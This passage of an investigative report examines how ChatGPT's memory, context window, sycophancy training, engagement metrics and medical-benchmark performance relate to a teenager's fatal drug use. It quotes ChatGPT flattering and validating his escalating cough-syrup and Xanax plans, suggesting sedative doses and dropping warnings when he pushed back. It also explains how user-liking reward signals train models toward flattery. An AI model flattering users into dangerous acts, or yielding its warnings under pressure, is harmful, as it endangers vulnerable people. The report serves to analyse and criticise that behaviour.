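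So "full" describes the length of a list. Nelson's list could have been mostly about homework and video games, and we can infer little from its length about how much any note affected a reply. A full list also doesn't mean that ChatGPT had 18 months of conversations available when it replied.

A full list can also go out of date because it has no room for new notes. If Nelson's list filled up before 17 May 2025, ChatGPT could not have saved a note about the Xanax overdose his friend reported that day, but the year-old note about his interest in drugs would have stayed. ChatGPT could then have drawn on the friend's report in Nelson's last conversation only through the newer feature, if his account had it.

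### Whether the notes shaped the drug advice

The evidence is much stronger that ChatGPT failed to act on the first note than that it used the note to tailor its advice. It discussed doses with Nelson for months even though his account recorded a serious drug problem. A doctor who saw that in a patient's file would be very reluctant to suggest Xanax, which is addictive, for an upset stomach.

The evidence of tailoring is weaker. ChatGPT did adjust its answers to Nelson's weight and tolerance, but he often typed such details into the conversation himself, so it didn't need memory to do this. Nobody has published a proper test, which would put the same questions to GPT-4o many times with his saved notes and many times without them.

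OpenAI's own tests suggest that ChatGPT often failed to use what it had stored. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI scored the 2025 system at 67.9% for factual recall and 55.3% for following users' preferences, and the 2026 system at 82.8% and 71.3%. By these figures, the memory system in use during Nelson's last weeks failed about a third of the time to recall relevant facts, even on a paid plan.

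These scores do not measure whether memory makes ChatGPT safer or more dangerous. OpenAI wants good memory to carry useful context forward, follow preferences and constraints, and stay up to date. As an example of a preference, it says a vegetarian should get vegetarian meal ideas without having to ask. Most people want this, but a model that handled the note of 27 June in the same way would treat drugs as one of Nelson's interests and try to be helpful about them. That note may well have done more harm than the one about his drug problem, which at least gave the model a reason to be careful.

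Other users have blamed memory for changes in how ChatGPT talked to them. A man who had told it about his abusive past said to Futurism that it began to sound religious and kept returning to the worst parts of his childhood. He thought this happened because he had given it "so much context to grab from". This is one man's impression, but it shows how stored details could encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) goes further, alleging that GPT-4o used intimate data about another user "to keep him hooked". Some of the same lawyers represent Nelson's family, so the Lines complaint adds little independent support to the family's.

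Memory also makes it harder to show that the switch to GPT-4o changed ChatGPT's answers. The best evidence that it did is that the new behaviour persisted across conversations. But from June 2024, ChatGPT could add notes about Nelson's drug use to every new conversation. If those notes made drug questions seem normal for this user, they could account for part of the change. A fair comparison of the old and new models would need to be run with memory switched off.

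### The "compressed" context window

According to PPC Land, the complaint alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to use a "compressed" context window that left out earlier warnings and refusals, so each new reply was based on a history in which Nelson's drug use looked normal.

The word "compressed" has some basis. OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o*, a page for software developers, gives the GPT-4o model used in ChatGPT a window of 128,000 tokens. But most people used the model through ChatGPT's website or app, where the limit depended on their plan. OpenAI's *Pricing*, a table of plans from shortly before GPT-4o came out, lists 8,000 tokens for free users, 32,000 for the Plus plan and 128,000 only for large organisations.

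The limits that applied in 2025 are less clear. In *We need bigger context windows in ChatGPT* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, customers were still complaining about the 8,000 and 32,000 token limits. One posted a reply from OpenAI's support staff saying Plus users got 128,000 tokens with GPT-4o. Others didn't believe it, and one pointed out that OpenAI's description of the plan listed 32,000.

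Even if the lower figures are right, the same limits applied to the models before GPT-4o, because the table predates it. When ChatGPT was refusing Nelson's drug questions in April 2024, its context window was probably no bigger than the one he had a year later, so the window's size can't explain why the refusals stopped. A larger window also wouldn't have brought back the refusals of 2023 and 2024, because they were in separate conversations.

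Where the limit could matter is within one very long chat, like the ten-hour conversation of 17 May. Suppose that a typical question from Nelson ran to 20 words and a typical reply to 250, or about 360 tokens together. The table shows roughly how much of a conversation would fit:

| Plan | Window in tokens | Words | Exchanges that fit | Exchanges an hour that would fill it in ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
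| Free | 8,000 | 6,000 | 22 | 2 |
| Plus | 32,000 | 24,000 | 89 | 9 |
| Enterprise | 128,000 | 96,000 | 356 | 36 |

The real numbers would be a little lower, because OpenAI's instructions and the saved notes take up space too.

Nelson was averaging more than 45 messages a day by then. On the free plan, ChatGPT's warning about a life-threatening emergency would very likely have dropped out of the context window by the time he asked about his blurred vision. On Plus, it might have dropped out on a day of heavy use, and with a 128,000-token window it would almost certainly have remained. The complaint may therefore be right about 17 May, but that depends on which plan Nelson had, which nobody has reported. In another long chat, ChatGPT referred to "everything you've told me over the last 9 hours", but a model can write that without having all nine hours of text in its context window.

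The explanation doesn't work for the night he died. ChatGPT's line about "how people stop breathing" came earlier in the same conversation as its advice to take Xanax. SFGATE dates that conversation to 31 May, and he asked about Xanax at 12:21 a.m., so the conversation had probably lasted 21 minutes at most. Even the smallest context window should have held that much text. ChatGPT also repeated that the combination was dangerous in the same reply that gave him a dose.

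Losing old text can also make a chatbot more cautious. FlowingData's *Falling in love with a chatbot* (2025) summarises a New York Times story about a woman who had a romance with ChatGPT. She reached the limit after about a week, or around 30,000 words, and had to start again each time. The first time, the new version kept the outline of the relationship but lost the details, and she had to coax it back into sexual talk. In Nelson's long chats, any old messages that dropped out would have included permissive answers as well as warnings.

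A bigger window might not have helped much either. Paul Gauthier, who develops a programming tool called aider, found that models including GPT-4o got confused beyond about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens and stopped following the instructions at the start of the text. He based this on his experience with code rather than a controlled test, but if the same thing happens in ordinary conversation, a warning can lose its effect while still inside the window. Straight Arrow News' *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* calls this kind of decline "context rot".

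The family's point about lost warnings may apply better to memory than to the context window. Saved notes mostly record facts about the user rather than warnings ChatGPT gave. They can therefore carry a person's interest in drugs into the next conversation and leave out everything ChatGPT said about the dangers.

### How memory could reveal a pattern of risk

The same feature could have helped protect Nelson. His question at 12:21 was about nausea, but his account also had a note of a serious drug problem, a question from December about how much Xanax and alcohol would be lethal, and a report of a huge Xanax overdose two weeks earlier. A model given all of this would have had strong reasons to advise against any Xanax and to ask whether someone was with him.

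OpenAI now makes a similar argument. *Our commitment to community safety* points out that a message can seem harmless on its own but form part of a worrying pattern within a conversation or across several. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that a specially trained model writes for use in rare, high-risk situations. The company keeps them separate from ordinary memory, and turning memory off does not disable such safety uses, according to its help page. This supports the family's view that stored information can be a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had such a system working in 2025.

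OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited time. Depending on how long that is, a summary might have included the overdose report of 17 May but not the note of June 2024. Keeping summaries longer would preserve more of this information, but it would also preserve the drug history of people who had since recovered, and it could attribute one person's drug problem to another. For example, Nelson's friend typed the overdose report on Nelson's account. If the friend had been asking about his own overdose, ChatGPT might have stored it as Nelson's.

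## Flattery, attachment and Nelson's reliance on ChatGPT

Nelson brought ChatGPT problems that many people would take to a friend. SFGATE reported that he was using drugs heavily to treat his anxiety and depression. He vented his frustrations to the chatbot and asked whether Zoloft, an antidepressant, might help him talk to his parents. ChatGPT often answered him affectionately, and his family argues that this made him less likely to question its drug advice.

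### Affection and trust in the chats

After one answer about mixing Xanax and alcohol, Nelson typed, "ok thanks love you pookie." ChatGPT replied, "Love you too, stay safe out there, pookie!" and added a blue heart. People his age often use "pookie" as a joke, so his message is weak evidence that he was attached to the chatbot. ChatGPT copied his tone even though they had just been discussing two drugs that can kill when taken together.

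The complaint quotes promises that sound more serious, according to PPC Land. ChatGPT told Nelson it was there "whenever you need to talk, no matter what". On 3 September 2024 it wrote, "You're never alone." If the family is right that Nelson started at Merced that autumn, he had just arrived. Nobody has published the message that prompted this promise, and the promise may have comforted him. But ChatGPT acts only when someone sends it a message, so it did nothing when he stopped typing on the night he died.

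The complaint cites an April 2023 exchange in which ChatGPT answered Nelson impersonally as evidence of how much the chatbot had changed. But he had asked about current news, and most people would want an impersonal answer to that. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) provides better evidence of a change. This New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had, over several years, helped turn "a prudent robot" into "a warm, empathetic friend".

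Nelson's use grew steadily over the same period, to about 1,400 messages a month. If the complaint's graphs count ChatGPT's replies as well as his own messages, he was typing about 23 messages a day rather than 45. His daily count probably varied widely, since one ten-hour conversation could account for a large share of a month's messages. He was still using ChatGPT for homework and computer problems, so the growth could reflect usefulness as well as attachment.

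Nelson's trust in ChatGPT is easier to establish. He told his mother that it "had to be right" after she questioned whether it was always reliable, according to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026). Yet in the chats he often refused to accept its answers. He ordered it not to dodge a question, and when it warned him about a high dose of Xanax, he changed the wording and got a different answer. The complaint alleges that the model quickly reversed its position when he showed even mild displeasure.

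That combination was dangerous because Nelson could push ChatGPT towards the answer he wanted and then trust that answer as if it came from "everything on the internet". His stepfather, Angus Scott, told CBS News that users are less likely to get "a grounded opinion" from a chatbot that tries to validate them.

### The cough syrup conversation

The clearest example is a long conversation about cough syrup. Many cough syrups contain dextromethorphan, which suppresses coughing at normal doses and can cause hallucinations and a feeling of leaving one's body at much higher ones. PPC Land dates a chat about this to 26 May 2025, five days before Nelson died and nine days after his friend reported the Xanax overdose. SFGATE doesn't date the conversation it quotes, but ChatGPT recommended the same amounts in both, so they are almost certainly the same conversation.

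ChatGPT planned Nelson's doses around how intoxicated he wanted to be and told him the plan would "minimize nausea, anxiety, and bad vibes". It called the levels of intoxication "plateaus", a term common on Reddit. It also offered him a playlist that included songs by Travis Scott.

*ChatGPT Gave Teen Advice to Get Higher on Drugs Until He Died*, by Wilkins, quotes a message in which Nelson asked ChatGPT, "I want to go full trippy peaking hard, can you help me?" ChatGPT answered, "Hell yes," and told him he was in "the perfect window". Nelson raised the idea himself, but ChatGPT's reply was at least as enthusiastic as his request.

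While the drug was taking effect, Nelson told ChatGPT that he would probably keep texting because he had "kinda gotten stuck in a loop of asking you things". It replied, "I'm here for it, so keep texting away." People who take hallucinogens sometimes ask a sober friend to stay with them. ChatGPT was filling that role, but it could not see whether he was overheating or hard to wake, and it could not call an ambulance. He had described something close to a compulsion, which was a good reason to ask whether anyone was with him.

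Nearly ten hours into the conversation, Nelson wrote that he might take more next time. ChatGPT called this "a really solid and smart takeaway" and told him, partly in bold type, "You're showing good harm reduction instincts." Later it described his new plan as "rational and focused" and added, "You're doing this right."

Harm reduction means making drug use less dangerous for people who will not or cannot stop, and taking more of a drug makes it more dangerous. The praise had some basis, because the plan was to take the cough syrup alone, and avoiding mixtures is standard advice. But ChatGPT used that precaution to approve a plan that the larger dose made more dangerous overall. It also told him that he was "learning from experience", although he had learned only that he could survive a smaller amount.

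Nelson's kratom use made the plan riskier, because kratom slows the body's breakdown of dextromethorphan and can make its effect stronger and longer than expected. Large amounts of dextromethorphan can also react dangerously with antidepressants such as Zoloft. Nelson had asked ChatGPT about Zoloft, but nobody has reported whether he ever took it. ChatGPT does not mention either risk in the published passages of the conversation.

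The complaint calls ChatGPT "a validator of harmful behaviors" and alleges that it "gamified the pursuit of getting high" with emojis, according to ABA Journal. "Validator" fits this conversation well, but "gamified" is a stretch, since the closest thing to a game was the talk of plateaus, which drug users had invented. Dupré quotes the complaint's claim that ChatGPT asked whether it could make playlists to set Nelson's mood. This was probably a general tendency of the model rather than a response to what it had learned about him. In the test that PBS reported on, ChatGPT also offered unprompted playlists for a drug-fuelled party, though it had no history with the researchers.

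### How training rewards flattery

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models, which prioritize pleasing users over accuracy, as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators" to make their answers look better without improving them. Ordinary training can make a model flatter people even if nobody programs it to.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores the model's practice replies on several measures, called "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weighted total of these scores determines which replies training favours.

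The weights matter a great deal. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for how much users like it, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. These numbers are made up, but they show the problem:

| Weight on quality | Weight on users' liking | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Training favours the honest reply under the first set of weights and the flattering one under the second, although the replies themselves are the same. Over many thousands of such comparisons, the model learns a general habit of pleasing people, which can carry over to subjects its trainers never considered.

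Such a habit is risky when users ask about drugs. Someone planning to get high will usually prefer encouragement to a warning. A person who later dies or goes to hospital is unlikely to return and mark the reply as bad, so ratings given on the spot miss the worst outcomes. If Nelson had clicked a button to record his approval of the cough syrup plan, the reply would have counted as a success.

### The update of April 2025

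On 25 April 2025, a month before Nelson died, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, and users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising everything. As a joke, someone proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". On 2 May it published a longer account, explaining that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI added that saved memory could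 make sycophancy worse in some cases.

The first account describes ratings from those buttons as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second describes them as an addition in the April update. The difference matters for Nelson because if OpenAI had used the ratings before that update, earlier versions of GPT-4o had learned from them too, though the ratings may have counted for less.

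Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it and later called this "the wrong call". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. They also report that OpenAI chose the released version, known internally as HH, from a handful of candidates. Four employees told them that users who tried HH were more likely to come back every day. The team in charge of tone objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going.

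None of Nelson's dated chats is from the few days when HH was running. But withdrawing HH did not make ChatGPT neutral. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Both descriptions can be true, since GG could flatter people less than HH but still too much.

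Nelson was probably talking to GG in May 2025, when ChatGPT praised his plan for cough syrup. But GG cannot explain all of ChatGPT's responses to him. ChatGPT told him "You're never alone" more than six months before OpenAI released GG, and gave him advice about Xanax and cannabis in February.

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the withdrawn model had been "urging impulsive actions" and that such behaviour could raise concerns about "emotional over-reliance, or risky behavior". It also admitted that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. So OpenAI had described the general danger in public 24 days before the cough syrup conversation. But the post does not mention drugs, and OpenAI believed that going back to the older version had dealt with the worst of the problem.

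### GPT-4o's retirement and the protests

Users' attachment to GPT-4o became obvious in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew the model as it launched GPT-5. The withdrawal set off what Platformer called "the largest user backlash in the company's history". Within days, Altman agreed to keep GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these customers had wanted more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's style.

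On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. According to OpenAI, business and university customers could still use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. The company made no change at the time for software developers, who reach its models through a separate service.

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how people built their own copies of GPT-4o. Others begged Altman to keep the model, and a podcast he appeared on received thousands of messages about it. One user compared how different models said "I love you" and wrote, "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it." Some complained that the newer GPT-5.2 was colder, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged such relationships. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, said that some users could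 grieve for the model as they would for a friend.

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez converts this to about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. But 0.1% of the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had by late 2025 would be 800,000. Even 800,000 users would be a small and unusual group, because by then people had to pay for GPT-4o and deliberately select it.

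The protests are good evidence that some people could become strongly attached to GPT-4o, but much weaker evidence about Nelson, who used it when it was the default model and never had to choose it over a colder one. They also help explain why OpenAI kept a model it had criticised for flattery. The customers who complained about losing it were paying for it, and many of them liked the trait that made it risky.

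### Whether heavy use causes isolation

Leila Turner-Scott believes that ChatGPT drew her son away from other people. "He had friends, he had really great friends," she told SFGATE, but he was "withdrawing more and more into ChatGPT" and felt that it was his best friend. If she is right, the chatbot harmed him before it advised him on doses. But he may also have turned to it because he was already anxious, depressed and using drugs that he wanted to hide.

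Research on other users links heavy ChatGPT use to worse mental and social outcomes but does not establish which comes first. In the autumn of 2024, safety researchers at OpenAI and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. They also ran a month-long study in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. They randomly assigned participants to voice or text, partly to learn whether a more humanlike voice would affect emotional wellbeing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes. They also had more emotional conversations, sometimes with pet names like Nelson's "pookie".

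Random assignment makes this a good test of voice against text, but not of heavy use, because participants decided how much to chat. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, using it more may leave less time for friends, or depression may cause both loneliness and heavy use. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask a random half of heavy users to cut down and then see whether their lives improved. Nelson was also far from an average participant, so we could infer little about him even from a clear result.

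Experiments on flattery give better evidence of cause. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Stanford computer scientist Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, some participants received flattering replies about a conflict with another person and others received more neutral ones. The flattered participants became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies more highly, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

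The researchers controlled which replies people saw, so the flattery must have caused the difference. The effect on trust is closest to Nelson's case, since people trusted the model more when it gave them worse advice. But the experiments concerned quarrels rather than drugs, and they measured what people intended to do after short conversations. No controlled experiment has shown that flattery makes people take more drugs, and such an experiment would be hard to run ethically.

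After the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations and found that 0.15% of users showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". The team also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate is 560,000 people. On the same basis, 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

This estimate could easily be too low for the period when Nelson was using ChatGPT, because OpenAI made it after replacing GPT-4o with a less flattering default model. It also depends on what users type, and someone can rely heavily on a chatbot without expressing feelings about it. Many of Nelson's published messages are practical questions about drugs, which a search for emotional language might miss. Relying on ChatGPT for medical judgement was the more immediate danger to him, and no estimate from OpenAI covers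 that.

In his last weeks Nelson was still confiding in people, although he told ChatGPT much more. On 17 May a worried friend used his account to ask about an overdose. That month Nelson also told his mother about his addiction and went with her to a clinic. Her first impression had been that he was easy-going and had nothing to hide.

Turner-Scott has spent more than 40 hours reading the chats in his account, so she has a detailed view of his relationship with ChatGPT, but there is no comparable record of his conversations with friends. "Best friend" is her description, and he does not use it in any published message. She may still be right, because she knew him and could compare the chats with how he behaved at home. Her conclusion would be more certain if his friends had said publicly whether they saw less of him.

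### Whether OpenAI designed ChatGPT to hold attention

The complaint alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to encourage longer sessions and more messages. It also alleges that the company weakened the model's guardrails for the same purpose, according to the Daily Journal. In the Tech Justice Law press release, Meetali Jain, one of the family's lawyers, calls ChatGPT "deliberately designed to maximize engagement with users, whatever the cost".

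OpenAI has denied that this is its aim. Its post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) states, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention," and says that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it has worked. The company announced reminders to take a break during long sessions and admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

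In the same post, OpenAI says it tracks whether people return each day, week or month, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People often do return to products because they are useful, but they also return to things that flatter them or that they can't stop using. Counting returns cannot distinguish a satisfied customer from someone "stuck in a loop". Nelson's frequent use in May 2025 would have counted as a sign that ChatGPT was useful to him.

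The internal evidence that OpenAI valued return visits is stronger than the evidence that it valued long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people came back had become an important measure for the team building ChatGPT. The company then released the HH version, which did well on that measure, over the objections of the staff responsible for tone. If OpenAI builds several versions of a model and keeps choosing the ones that people return to, its models will tend to become harder to stop using, even if it never explicitly trains them to maximise engagement.

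OpenAI had a financial reason to want loyal users but less reason to want very long conversations. In 2025 it earned much of its income from subscriptions, and a subscriber who sends 1,400 messages a month pays the same as one who sends 14 but costs more in computing power. Advertising gives it more reason to want long conversations, but PPC Land dates OpenAI's self-service tool for US advertisers to May 2026, a year after Nelson died.

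ChatGPT invited Nelson to continue the conversation. It told him to "keep texting away", and on the last night it asked him to report back on his nausea. Such invitations could come from a deliberate effort to lengthen sessions or from raters who preferred replies that ended with an offer of more help, and the chats don't show which.

The documented evidence shows that OpenAI wanted people to come back, measured whether they did, and in at least one case let that measure outweigh its own staff's doubts about an update. But the company withdrew the update within days, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it pursued this "whatever the cost". Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her concerns dated from 2020, when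 she tested an earlier OpenAI model with questions about suicide and eating disorders and sometimes got detailed, disturbing guidance.

The pressure continued after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" inside the company and wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by year's end.

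## What tests show about chatbots on drug and overdose questions

Nelson's logs show what ChatGPT told one person. To estimate how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice, researchers ask it a fixed set of questions and have doctors, or another AI model, judge the answers. The best-known tests cover health in general, so they are only indirectly relevant to his case. The most detailed test on drug use dates from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones it examined.

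### GPT-4o's scores on HealthBench

SFGATE reported that OpenAI had scored the version of ChatGPT Nelson used at 32% on "realistic" health conversations and 0% on "hard" ones. A chart from OpenAI gives the same figures for GPT-4o. The scores come from HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in May 2025, less than three weeks before Nelson died.

HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic conversations, and doctors wrote separate criteria for each one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar Chinese test, reports that HealthBench involved 262 doctors and has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The model under test writes the next reply, and GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, checks it against the criteria. The reply gains points for good behaviour and loses points for harmful behaviour. Its score is its total divided by the maximum possible.

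The criteria and points below are an invented example of what doctors might write for Nelson's question about Xanax and nausea. The last column applies them to the published part of ChatGPT's reply.

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that kratom and Xanax are dangerous together | +8 | Yes |
| Advises against taking any Xanax | +10 | No |
| Asks whether he has been drinking | +6 | No |
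| Lists signs that call for an ambulance | +6 | No |
| Suggests a dose of a sedative | −10 | Yes |

A perfect reply would earn 30 points. This one earns 8 and loses 10, for a score of −2, or about −7%, even though it contains a real warning.

OpenAI averages the scores over all the conversations and reports a negative average as zero. GPT-4o's 0% therefore means that penalties cancelled out whatever credit the model earned on 1,000 conversations OpenAI had picked for their difficulty, not that every answer was useless. The 32% is also a share of points, not of conversations handled correctly, so it is misleading for SFGATE to call a newer model's score a "success rate".

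In the same chart, GPT-4o scores 88.7% on a version of the test that counts only criteria at least two doctors had validated, and OpenAI's lawyers could quote that figure as accurately as SFGATE quoted the 0%.

OpenAI's o3, which paying customers could already use in Nelson's last weeks, scored 59.8% overall on the same test and 31.6% on the hard set. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4o was much worse at health questions than another model the company was selling.

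### How newer models score

In June 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 57.0% on HealthBench and 33.1% on its hard set, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench* page, which collects results from OpenAI's documents. Both scores are adjusted for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. The unadjusted scores are 55.6% and 31.1%, slightly below o3's scores a year earlier.

That result would be strange if HealthBench still measured progress well. o3 may have written longer replies. The test may also no longer be useful for comparing strong models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that selects and reruns medical tests, tried HealthBench on eight models and dropped it because their scores were too similar.

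Direct comparisons by doctors show clearer progress. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these replies with the models'. Across 3,500 responses, the reviewers rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above those of both the doctors and the older models, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. Free ChatGPT users got this model in May 2026. OpenAI doesn't give a separate result for questions about recreational drugs.

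By November, *InclusionMed* had tested 22 models on five sets of medical tasks. Gemini 4 Argon led with 49.1 out of 100, and GPT-6 Astra scored 45.1. All five sets involve the work of doctors, medical researchers or healthcare administrators. None represents patients and the public, so the results don't show how these models would answer someone like Nelson.

On questions from clinicians, the ten best models all scored higher for communicating with patients than for making clinical decisions, a finding that is still relevant to Nelson. In an interview for *Harm Reduction Without Humans*, an article in the drug policy magazine Filter, Dr. Curtis warned that replies can sound compassionate and well informed and still contain critical errors. People judge advice partly by how it sounds, so they will tend to trust a model too much if it communicates better than it makes decisions.

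### ChatGPT Health and the emergencies it missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its health service for the public, on 7 January 2026, two days after SFGATE published Nelson's story. Within four days, a team led from Mount Sinai in New York had asked it 960 medical questions. The family's complaint cites the team's results in its request that a court pause the service.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 30 medical scenarios across 21 fields to test ChatGPT Health. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood test results. They ran each version in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race and sex. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. Three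 physicians had already set the correct level, or two acceptable levels for borderline cases.

Among the cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health did best on those of intermediate urgency. It was right 93% of the time when the patient needed a doctor within weeks and 77% of the time when the patient needed one within a day or two. For people who could stay at home, it was right only 35% of the time, and its mistake was usually to send them to a doctor unnecessarily. For emergencies, it was right 48% of the time. In the other 33 of 64 emergency replies, it told people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they needed immediate care.

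Those 64 replies cover only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health underrated diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32 replies, and an asthma attack close to respiratory failure in 28 of 32. In a separate check on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, it made no such mistake in 128 replies.

The asthma patient was still wheezing after using an inhaler four times. In the version with test results, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised. ChatGPT Health identified this as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", then added that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure and that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

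According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, such cases were clinically similar to Nelson's final hours. The similarity is limited, because although carbon dioxide builds up in both, someone having an asthma attack is struggling to breathe through narrowed airways and knows something is wrong. Someone sedated by kratom and Xanax may be losing the drive to breathe and may feel only sleepy, so a chatbot could recognise one danger and miss the other. None of the clear emergencies in the test was an overdose, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* lists medication safety as a subject for later work. In the test, ChatGPT Health ran on a small version of GPT-5, while Nelson used GPT-4o.

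Another part of the study is closer to Nelson's December 2024 question about lethal amounts of Xanax and alcohol. A 27-year-old patient told ChatGPT Health, "I've thought about taking a lot of pills." A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 replies when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood tests. Normal blood tests don't show that someone is safe from suicide, so something other than the patient's risk determined whether the banner appeared.

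### The dispute over the 52% figure

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argued in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that much of the emergency result came from how the test asked its questions. The Mount Sinai team had required ChatGPT Health to answer with a letter from A to D and forbidden it to ask anything first, restrictions that real users don't impose.

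ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, where Fraile Navarro and colleagues work, so they gave the original vignettes to six other models, including GPT-5.4. They also rewrote each vignette the way a patient might put it, and let the models answer some versions in their own words. Two AI judges then converted those answers into the four levels. These are the results for the four emergency vignettes:

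| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-rated |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 21% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50% |

A model could therefore look safe or dangerous depending on the format. The free-text answers that counted as failures typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a test came back high or symptoms got worse. The judges scored this advice as care within 24 to 48 hours.

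This is a strong objection to using 52% as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. The figure comes from two illnesses, and on the four basic vignettes, without the 16 variations, ChatGPT Health itself got only one wrong. But the asthma problem did reappear. When the vignette gave only symptoms, the six models under-rated the asthma in at least 8 of 12 replies, whether they answered by letter or in free text. The correct answer is also in dispute, because the physician who checked the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't agree that the emergency department was the only acceptable choice.

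Their defence of conditional advice works less well for an overdose. "Go to hospital if you get worse" is reasonable advice for someone who is awake and can check a glucose meter. A person who has taken several depressants may fall asleep before getting worse, and then can't check anything. ChatGPT's last published advice to Nelson had the same weakness.

Other triage studies have had conflicting results. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, 88% of the models' mistakes were too cautious, and with an ordinary prompt they recognised both emergency cases every time. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used Japanese descriptions of symptoms, found that a model repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action despite serious warning signs. The first study had only two emergency cases and the second only two emergency illnesses, so the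 choice of cases can easily decide the result.

### Breathing questions in July 2026

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of emergencies. In July 2026, the researchers asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung disease, twice each, for a total of 900 replies. Fifty of the questions described someone who needed emergency care at once. Two respiratory physicians judged the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them, and a third settled their main disagreements.

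| First set of replies | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, all questions | 88% | 81% | 74% |
| Acceptable, emergencies | 78% | 68% | 58% |
| Emergencies under-rated | 8% | 16% | 22% |

ChatGPT's 8% is 4 replies out of 50, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. The 8% is still much lower than January's 52%, but the two tests used different questions and different versions of ChatGPT, so the drop doesn't measure how much ChatGPT improved.

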